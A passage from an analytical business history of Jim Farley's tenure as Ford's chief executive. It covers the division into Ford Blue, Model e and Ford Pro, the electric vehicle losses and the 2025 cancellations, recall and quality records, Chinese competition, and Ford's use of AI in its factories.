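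Farley's own contribution was to increase the number of electric vehicles Ford planned to build. Ford's *2021 Highlights* (2022) reports that the company had doubled its planned electric vehicle capacity for 2023, to 600,000. Demand seemed to justify this. Reservations for the Lightning reached 120,000 by August 2021 and 200,000 by March 2022. Thai-Tang calculated that the first 120,000 would amount to more than half of the electric pickups that forecasters expected Americans to buy in 2023. The Lightning would also be simpler to build than the ordinary F-150, because Ford offered it in one body style instead of 55 variants.

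Not all reservations become orders, however. Ford had taken 190,000 deposits for the petrol Bronco and turned 125,000 of them, about two thirds, into firm orders. The Lightning was the best-selling electric pickup in the United States in 2023, and the Mach-E ranked third among all electric vehicles, but the electric vehicle market was smaller than Ford had planned for. Fortune (2024) reported that Ford halved Lightning production in December 2023 and built more Broncos and Rangers instead.

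### One company, three businesses

On 2 March 2022 Farley announced that he was dividing Ford's vehicle business. "Our legacy organization has been holding us back," he said at a Ford news conference (Ford, 2022).

Ford Blue would make petrol and hybrid vehicles and generate cash. Its president, Kumar Galhotra, had to save up to $3 billion, mainly by simplifying the range and spending less on warranty repairs and advertising. Ford Model e would design electric vehicles and write the software for everything Ford made, including Blue's pickups. Ford Pro, by then almost a year old, would sell vehicles from both divisions to commercial customers.

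Paul Eisenstein, a reporter from The Detroit Bureau, asked why Ford could not do this under its existing structure, and added that other carmakers had reorganised and faced years of turmoil. Farley answered that Ford was asking the same people to do everything. Lisa Drake, the chief operating officer for North America, would go from a meeting about computer chips to one about raw materials for batteries. He wanted one team to concentrate on cash and the other on invention, because "we cannot ask the team to do both at the same time".

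Some investors would have preferred Ford to sell shares in the electric business separately, when electric start-ups were fashionable. Farley said he had considered this carefully and rejected it because Ford had enough capital and each business needed the other. Blue could use its volume to get better prices on glass, seats and sheet metal for both, while Model e would supply Blue with software and driver-assistance systems. Probably the most important reason was that Blue was, in Farley's words, "a profit and cash engine for the entire enterprise". Model e went on to lose almost $12 billion in three years, which an independent company would have had to raise from investors.

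Farley made himself president of Model e, with Doug Field in charge of its products. He worried that the two sides would start to compete, or even create rival brands. He said he was leading the electric business "because I cannot allow any of that to happen at Ford".

Farley denied that he was winding down petrol vehicles. He said their sales might fall over time, but an electric pickup was not the best choice for someone pulling a horse trailer in Montana. He was also "betting on" Ford's dealers, while newer companies sold directly to the public. He thought start-ups pleased customers at first but disappointed them after three or four years, when parts wore out and there was no dealer to help.

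That day Ford (2022) also set harder targets. By 2026 the company would build more than 2 million electric vehicles a year, about a third of its output, and reach a margin of 10 per cent. Half of its output would be electric by 2030. Farley planned to invest more than $50 billion in electric vehicles and new technology by 2026. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley asked where Ford would find the metals, since 2 million vehicles might need 100,000 tonnes of nickel a year. Drake said Ford was close to securing supplies but had no contracts to announce.

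### What the separate accounts showed

Until the end of 2022 Ford reported its vehicle business by region, which combined the losses on electric vehicles with the profits of North America and the other markets. From 2023 it reported by business, according to DBusiness' *Ford Reports $2B Net Loss in 2022, $1.3B Net Gain in Q4* (2023). Ford's controller told WardsAuto that the change took hundreds of employees nearly a year. CNBC's *Ford's EV business lost $2 billion in 2022* explained that investors could now see how much the profits from petrol vehicles and fleets were paying for the electric ones.

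The table gives adjusted EBIT in billions of dollars. The 2022 figures for the three businesses come from CBT News' *Ford anticipates losing 3 billion on EV sales this year* (2023), and the figures for later years come from Ford's 2024 results, published by Automotive World.

| Business | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Blue | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Ford Model e | −2.1 | −4.7 | −5.1 |
| Ford Pro | 3.2 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
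| Whole company | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

The company totals also include Ford's lending arm and some smaller items. Ford's profit barely changed between 2022 and 2024, but much more of it came from Pro, which earned $5.8 billion more. Blue earned $1.5 billion less, and Model e lost $3 billion more.

The division between Blue and Pro partly reflects accounting choices. Blue builds most of what Pro sells and charges Pro a price that includes a markup, so the internal price determines how the profit is split between them. Pro's results also include all sales to rental companies and governments in the United States and Canada, according to Ford's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). But Pro's growth is probably too large for these choices to explain, and Ford's total revenue also rose.

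It is less clear that Pro grew for the reasons Farley gave in 2021. Its revenue rose 15 per cent in 2024, but it also sold 9 per cent more vehicles, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Ford had just brought out a new Super Duty pickup and a new Transit Custom van. Paid software subscriptions at Pro grew 27 per cent to nearly 650,000, but Ford's results release did not give the revenue from them, so it is hard to judge how much software added to the profit.

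#### The loss on each electric vehicle

Model e lost $5.076 billion in 2024 and sold about 105,000 vehicles to dealers and other customers, a loss of roughly $48,000 per vehicle. The same calculation gives about $41,000 for 2023 and about $37,000 for the last quarter of 2024 alone, the latter being the number in Electrek's *Ford beat Q4 2024 earnings but EV losses continue to pile up* (2025).

These figures overstate what Ford lost by building and selling one more car. Model e's costs include designing models that were years from sale and preparing to open battery plants. Ford would have spent that money even if it had sold no Mach-Es. The calculation also leaves out electric vehicles that Model e built and Pro sold. Fortune reported that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the 2023 loss at about $28,000 per vehicle, which implies that he divided by about 168,000 vehicles rather than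 the 116,000 in Model e's accounts.

A better test is whether the price of a car covers the cost of making it. In March 2023, Ford expected its first electric models to come close to covering their costs that year, counting only costs that rise with each vehicle built, such as materials (Ford, 2023). But prices then fell, and Model e's revenue per vehicle dropped from about $51,000 in 2023 to $37,000 in 2024. Ford cut Model e's costs by $1.4 billion in 2024, but revenue fell by $2 billion, so the loss grew. Spending on future models explains much of the loss, but current models also sold for far less than Ford had planned.

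### Targets and results

| Target | When Ford set or repeated it | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Company margin of 8% in 2023 | May 2021 | Missed, at 5.9% |
| Ford Pro revenue of $45 billion by 2025 | May 2021 | Passed early, with $66.9 billion in 2024 |
| Electric vehicles at 40% of sales by 2030, later half | May 2021, March 2022 | Not yet due. Model e had about 2% of Ford's sales |
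| Electric output at a rate of 600,000 a year by the end of 2023 | March 2023 | Missed. Model e sold 116,000 that year |
| 2 million electric vehicles a year by 2026 | March 2022 | Far out of reach. Model e sold 105,000 in 2024 |
| Model e margin of 8% by late 2026 | March 2023 | Dropped in February 2024 |
| Company margin of 10% by 2026 | March 2022 | 5.5%, with a lower profit forecast for 2025 |

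Ford Pro is the only clear success, and even that calls for some caution. Ford set the target before it decided exactly which sales belonged to Pro, so the 2019 baseline may not cover the same sales.

In March 2022 Ford thought it might reach the 8 per cent margin a year early. It forecast adjusted EBIT of $11.5 billion to $12.5 billion for 2022 but earned $10.4 billion. A strike by the United Auto Workers, the main union in its American factories, cost about $1.7 billion in 2023, according to WardsAuto's *Ford 2023 profits tempered by electric vehicle losses*. Adding that cost back would lift the 2023 margin only to about 6.9 per cent, so Ford would have missed its target even without the strike.

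Ford held on to its electric targets for longer than the market justified. In May 2023 it was still preparing to show investors how it would reach 2 million vehicles, and it had new contracts for battery materials (Ford, 2023). By early 2024 it had postponed some of its investment until demand caught up, which it blamed on customers moving to electric vehicles more slowly than the industry had expected (Ford, 2024). It later cancelled a large three-row electric SUV and took a charge of $1 billion. In the last quarter of 2024 Ford's US hybrid sales rose 26 per cent to 47,082, while its sales of fully electric vehicles rose 16 per cent to 30,176, according to interactive investor's *Ford manages record EV sales in 2024*.

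Farley's decision to keep investing in petrol and hybrid vehicles therefore protected Ford when his own forecast proved wrong. But Ford Blue also fell short in 2024, earning $5.3 billion instead of the $7 billion to $7.5 billion Ford had expected.

### Praise, the share price and the critics

Most of the praise came early. At an investor conference in February 2022, the analyst Rod Lache said he had always appreciated Farley's "candor and clarity". Lache thought that by restructuring in Europe, South America and India, Ford had already carried out the first two parts of its recovery, concentrating on its strengths and cutting costs, according to a transcript from Ford (2022).

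In May 2022, the Automotive Hall of Fame (2022) named Farley its Industry Leader of the year for "transforming Ford and the automotive industry to e-mobility solutions". The award came less than three months after he created Model e and almost a year before investors saw its accounts. It recognised what he had launched and announced, because nobody yet knew whether Ford could make money from it.

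Ford's share price had also roughly doubled in under ten months, from less than $7 when the company announced Farley's appointment in August 2020 to $13.95 on the day he presented Ford+. Some of this was a recovery from the pandemic. The price had been $8.82 at the end of January 2020, according to Ford's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2020), and $13.95 was 58 per cent above that.

The shares were at $12.54 on 28 June 2024 and closed at $9.89 on 3 February 2025. An investor who bought on the day of the Ford+ presentation had by then lost 29 per cent, before dividends. The price was still 12 per cent above its level before the pandemic, five years earlier.

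Ford's losses on electric vehicles drew the sharpest criticism. Joel Levington, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who estimated the loss per vehicle, called it "unsustainable". John Lawler, Ford's finance chief, had answered this kind of complaint in March 2023 by comparing Model e to a start-up, which loses money while it grows (Fortune, 2023). The defence was reasonable at the time. Model e had lost $900 million in 2021 and $2.1 billion in 2022, and Ford expected it to lose about $3 billion in 2023. It actually lost $4.7 billion that year, and in 2024 its revenue fell by a third while its losses grew, results that would make it hard for a start-up to find new investors.

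Lawler changed his argument in February 2024, saying that electric vehicles were "here to stay" and that Ford's next generation would make a profit within a year of launch. The more immediate problem, according to Electrek, was that the Lightning and the Mach-E were getting old just as Tesla's Cybertruck and Chevrolet's Equinox EV arrived.

Other critics pointed to problems beyond electric vehicles. Ford's shares fell again when it forecast a lower profit for 2025, and the Associated Press blamed "stubbornly high warranty expenses" and slow progress on costs, according to Value The Markets' *Ford shares slide as automaker forecasts weaker growth*. On his first day in the job, more than four years earlier, Farley had promised to fix both quality and cost. He now called them Ford's "two biggest areas of opportunity" and said both were within its control.

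## Electric-car losses, quality, China and AI, 2025 to 2026

On 15 December 2025 Farley abandoned most of the large electric vehicles Ford was developing. Ford (2025) expected to record about $19.5 billion in charges as a result, most of them in the last quarter of 2025 and the rest in 2026 and 2027. About $5.5 billion of the total would be cash. Most of the remainder was money Ford had already spent and no longer expected to earn back.

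About $8.5 billion of the charge was for cancelled models, according to Particle.news' *Ford Axes F-150 Lightning EV, Books $19.5 Billion Charge*. Ending a battery venture with South Korea's SK On accounted for roughly $6 billion, and programme expenses for about $5 billion.

Denning (2025) pointed out in *Will Ford's Massive EV Charge Be Another Dead End?* that the charge was larger than Ford's reported operating income for the past three years. It also exceeded the total assets of Model e. Ford's adjusted EBIT for 2022 to 2024 totalled $31 billion. That measure excludes the charge, so Ford could raise its 2025 forecast to about $7 billion on the same day. Judging Farley by adjusted EBIT alone therefore leaves out the largest single cost of his electric strategy.

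### What Ford cancelled

Ford had already stopped building the electric F-150 Lightning when it made the announcement. Electric motors will still drive the next Lightning's wheels, but an onboard petrol generator will extend its range to an estimated 700 miles or more, according to Ford's *The Ultimate No-Compromise Truck* (2025).

Ford also dropped a new electric truck that it had planned to build in Tennessee, and the factory there will make cheaper petrol trucks from 2029. It cancelled an electric van for Europe and another for North America, and will replace the North American one with a petrol and hybrid van.

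Ford now expects hybrids, extended-range vehicles and fully electric vehicles to make up about half of its worldwide sales by 2030, up from 17 per cent in 2025. In 2022 it had expected fully electric vehicles alone to reach that share. The new goal is much easier to meet because Ford already sells many hybrids.

The retreat left Ford with battery factories and too few electric cars to use their output. Under the agreement with SK On, a Ford subsidiary takes over the plants in Kentucky and SK On keeps the one in Tennessee. Ford plans to spend about $2 billion over two years on a new business making large storage batteries in Kentucky for data centres and the electricity grid. It aims to supply at least 20 gigawatt-hours a year by late 2027.

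### The cheaper platform

Ford's remaining electric work in North America depends on the Universal EV Platform, a common set of parts for a family of smaller and cheaper vehicles. The first will be a midsize pickup called the Fathom, which Ford plans to build in Louisville, Kentucky, from 2027. It will use lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheaper type that Ford will make in Michigan under licence. Ford has also changed its assembly process so that three lines will build the truck's front, rear and battery section at the same time, and workers will then join them.

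The Fathom truck should cost about $30,000, according to Stumpf's *The Fathom Is Ford's Shot At EV Redemption*. Farley told reporters it would take "a heck of an effort" to launch it on time, in large numbers and at the promised cost. Dow (2026) reported in *Ford wants to sell 100,000 Fathoms* that Ford hopes to sell that many in the first model year, which would make the truck an instant best-seller. Ford's Model e division sold about 105,000 vehicles in total in 2024, and Ford expects it to make its first profit by 2029.

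### Farley's explanation

In June 2026 Farley blamed part of the failure on Ford's own staff, saying the team behind its petrol vehicles had been too prejudiced against Model e to support a competitive electric platform. Washington (2026), in *“Strong Internal Prejudice Against Model E” Prevented a Competitive Ford EV Platform*, thought this explained the retreat better than any chart of demand.

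That goes too far. Ford had said in December that it was cancelling the vehicles because of weak demand, high costs and changes in regulation. Prejudice might account for some of the high costs. The Lightning was an adapted F-150 with a large, expensive battery, and a platform designed for electric vehicles from the start could have been cheaper. Ford gave the Universal EV Platform to a small, separate team in California, which fits Farley's account.

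Changes in federal policy, unrelated to the resentment inside Ford, affected the whole industry. According to Fortune (2025), Farley had expected the end of the federal tax credit for electric cars to halve their sales. The credit, worth up to $7,500, ended on 30 September 2025, eleven weeks before Ford announced the charge. *Ford Will Take $19.5 Billion Hit as It Rolls Back E.V. Plans* (Ewing, 2025) reported that the Trump administration also planned to weaken fuel-economy standards, which would give carmakers less reason to build electric cars.

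Policy is also only part of the answer, because Model e lost almost $10 billion in 2023 and 2024, when many buyers could still claim the credit. The most likely explanation is that Ford's electric vehicles already cost too much to make, and the loss of government support then removed the remaining case for the large ones. If prejudice contributed to the high costs, Farley bears some responsibility, because he made himself president of Model e in 2022 partly to stop the two sides of the company from working against each other.

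### Recalls and initial quality

By 26 December 2025, Ford had issued 152 recalls in the United States that year, breaking a decade-old industry record (Wehner and Genovese, 2025, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*). Six months later, Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's study of initial quality, which counts the problems owners report in the first months. It had ranked tenth the year before and had last come first sixteen years earlier (Cabili, 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*).

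Both results can be true because they describe different vehicles. The J.D. Power study covers only new ones, while a recall in 2025 may concern a car that Ford built ten years ago. Better factory work today cannot remove faults from cars already on the road. The study also counts owners' complaints about things like a confusing touchscreen, while carmakers issue recalls for safety defects and breaches of safety standards.

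Government pressure also explains part of the record. In November 2024 Ford agreed to pay a penalty of up to $165 million for recalling vehicles too slowly, and to review its recalls of the previous three years. *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, as saying that Ford seemed to have "a quality disaster on its hands" to anyone who did not know about the regulator's pressure. Some of the 2025 recalls may therefore show that Ford had become quicker to report defects, though it had still made the defective vehicles.

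The number of recalls probably fell in 2026. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths*, counted 249 over two years, which would leave fewer than 100 for 2026 if the period began in January 2025. Those 249 recalls affected just over 28 million vehicles, though a vehicle with several faults may be counted more than once. The article's title links two deaths to Ford's quality problems.

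Some owners were also waiting months for dealers to complete repairs in September 2026, largely because suppliers needed time to increase production of a replacement part, according to *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026).

LaReau put the cost of Ford's quality problems in the billions. By June 2026 Farley was saying that lower warranty and recall costs had saved "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". David Whiston, the Morningstar analyst who had expected Farley's appointment in 2020, agreed in *Ford Earnings* (2026) that Ford was doing well on warranty costs. The J.D. Power result is good evidence that Ford's new cars have improved, but it will take several years to know whether they last.

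### Plant visits, new managers and old engineers

Farley visited 13 plants in the year to July 2026. He told Noble he thought Ford ranked 25th in initial quality when he became chief executive. He said the causes went beyond quality control. Workers lacked proper tools, and some were not proud of their workplaces. He asked how Ford could expect them to beat Japanese and South Korean factories in those conditions.

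On his first visits, modelled on the gemba he had learned at Toyota, he met local union leaders and talked to staff without their managers. He wanted to know whether people felt safe and whether output came before quality at their plant. Later he questioned engineers and supply-chain staff about how Ford organised their work. Now he mostly tries to judge whether the improvement would survive if he and his managers left. By his count, Ford had taken up quality and then lost interest about four times during his career.

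His favourite part is kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous small improvements. Workers redesign their own stations, changing how they move and where materials arrive, and show him the results. He said they typically find savings of 5 to 10 per cent.

Farley gave much of the credit to Kumar Galhotra, now chief operating officer, and Bryce Currie, the chief manufacturing officer, both of whom he had promoted. He said that Ford used to have excellent plants whose methods never spread, and that Currie insists that every plant copy what works. In Farley's view, the plants in China and Mexico follow the process most consistently, while those in the United States have improved fastest. According to Carscoops' *Ford Fired Two-Thirds Of The Bosses* (2026), the company dismissed most of the managers who had said its trucks were good enough.

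Ford also hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, Cabili reported. Many of its most experienced people had left before passing on what they knew. The veterans now train younger engineers and lead sessions to find the causes of faults. Farley gave low-pressure casting, a way of forming metal parts that takes long experience to get right, as an example of the knowledge Ford needed. Ford had created some of the shortage itself by cutting 7,000 jobs, and it then had to pay to get the experience back, according to Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026).

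The Fathom will test these changes. In spring 2026, technical specialists found more than 120 problems with the truck that needed urgent attention, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Worst CEOs Of 2026* (McIntyre, 2026). McIntyre considered this perhaps the best example of Ford's failure on quality. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems a carmaker normally finds at that stage. Ford hired specialists to find faults early, and these were found more than a year before the truck was due on sale. The same faults would be a much worse sign if they reached customers.

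### Chinese carmakers

Farley told employees in July 2026 that Chinese electric cars could reach the United States in five to ten years, according to Popa (2026), *Ford CEO tells employees Chinese EVs could reach the US*, which cited Reuters. Trade barriers had so far kept them almost entirely out of the country. On his timetable, the Fathom would be on sale for roughly four to nine years before it competed with them there.

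*Ford's CEO says it is too late for Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Farley thinks Europe has already lost its chance to keep Chinese carmakers out. It also reported that Ford itself plans to build vehicles with the Chinese carmaker Geely in Valencia, Spain, from 2028. The two companies know each other well, since Geely bought Volvo from Ford in 2010. Ford has also agreed to develop electric vehicles with Renault.

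These ties have caused him trouble in Washington. In September 2026 he said that a letter from Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, criticising Ford's links with China rested on "basic misunderstandings" that a five-minute call could have cleared up (Compton, 2026, *Ford CEO says Duffy's letter reflected 'basic misunderstandings'*). He also denied that Ford was helping Chinese carmakers enter the country (TechRadar, *'We are not enabling the Chinese to come here'*). But Ford does have links with Chinese companies. Besides the venture with Geely, it licenses its new battery technology from CATL.

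In the current American market, Farley is more concerned about Japan and South Korea. He told Noble that Ford's best competitors were imports, and that a weak yen and tariffs on Ford's parts could give them a further cost advantage of 20 per cent. He was arguing for trade rules that would favour Ford, so his estimate is not neutral.

### AI

At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025, Farley said AI would replace "literally half" of white-collar workers in the United States. He argued that the country had focused on university degrees and neglected the skilled trades, where employers could not find enough people.

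He was more specific in September 2026, at a discussion with the heads of the clothing company Carhartt and the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker. He said jobs in call centres, spreadsheet work in finance and entry-level programming would be "changed and eliminated", according to *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He expected AI to help electricians and mechanics with harder tasks but not to replace them. Ford employs more than 10,000 skilled-trades workers, and their work is shifting towards repairing robots.

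Ford found in its own factories that experience can be hard to replace. It installed AI camera systems to inspect vehicles during assembly and fed its design requirements into other AI tools. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, admitted that the company had "mistakenly" thought this would be enough to produce good cars. The veteran engineers have since rebuilt the tools to catch defects before parts reach the line.

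Farley still wants Ford to use more AI. He tracks each plant's and team's use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Some plants south of the US border use 10 to 100 times as many as others in North America, and he sees a link between heavy use and quality. He has conceded that people can use many tokens without using AI well. The link may also exist because well-run plants adopt new tools sooner. In July 2026 he told Noble that AI tools were necessary but "not sufficient".

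### Results and guidance

Ford's adjusted EBIT fell by a third in 2025, to $6.8 billion on revenue of $187 billion, according to Value the Markets' *Ford's Adjusted EBIT Rises Amid Market Share Gains*. Ford lost about $2 billion to fires at Novelis, which supplies aluminium for its trucks, and another $2 billion to tariffs. Ford Pro's profit dropped from $9 billion to $6.8 billion. Model e lost $4.8 billion, slightly less than in 2024.

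Ford's results improved in 2026. In the third quarter, adjusted EBIT rose about 3 per cent to $2.7 billion, although revenue fell 2 per cent to $49.5 billion. Net profit fell 16 per cent to $2.05 billion (Jaussaud, 2026, *Ford limite la casse au troisième trimestre 2026*). Whiston called it a good quarter but noted that the same measure of profit had grown 21.6 per cent at General Motors.

Model e cut its quarterly loss by $352 million, or 25 per cent, which implies that it still lost about $1.1 billion. In the second quarter it had lost $919 million on revenue of $1 billion, AutoInformed reported. Ford Pro earned $1.7 billion in that quarter, $600 million less than a year earlier, as it recovered from the aluminium shortage.

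Ford began 2026 expecting adjusted EBIT of $8 billion to $10 billion. By October it expected $10.5 billion to $11 billion, and free cash flow of $6 billion to $7 billion, according to *福特汽车三季度总营收495.3亿美元，同比减少1.9%* (闫, 2026). The new profit forecast was slightly higher than Ford's profit in any year from 2022 to 2024, despite an extra $2.5 billion in raw-material costs. The third-quarter margin was only about 5.4 per cent, roughly half of what Farley had promised for 2026. He expects profit in 2027 to be about the same as in 2026.

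McIntyre's case against Farley began with the share price, which had fallen 44 per cent in five years. That figure depends heavily on the starting date. In December 2021, five years earlier, the shares were close to $20, having almost tripled since Ford announced his appointment. A 44 per cent fall from that price leaves them at about $11, well above the price of less than $7 in August 2020. Whiston valued them at $19.
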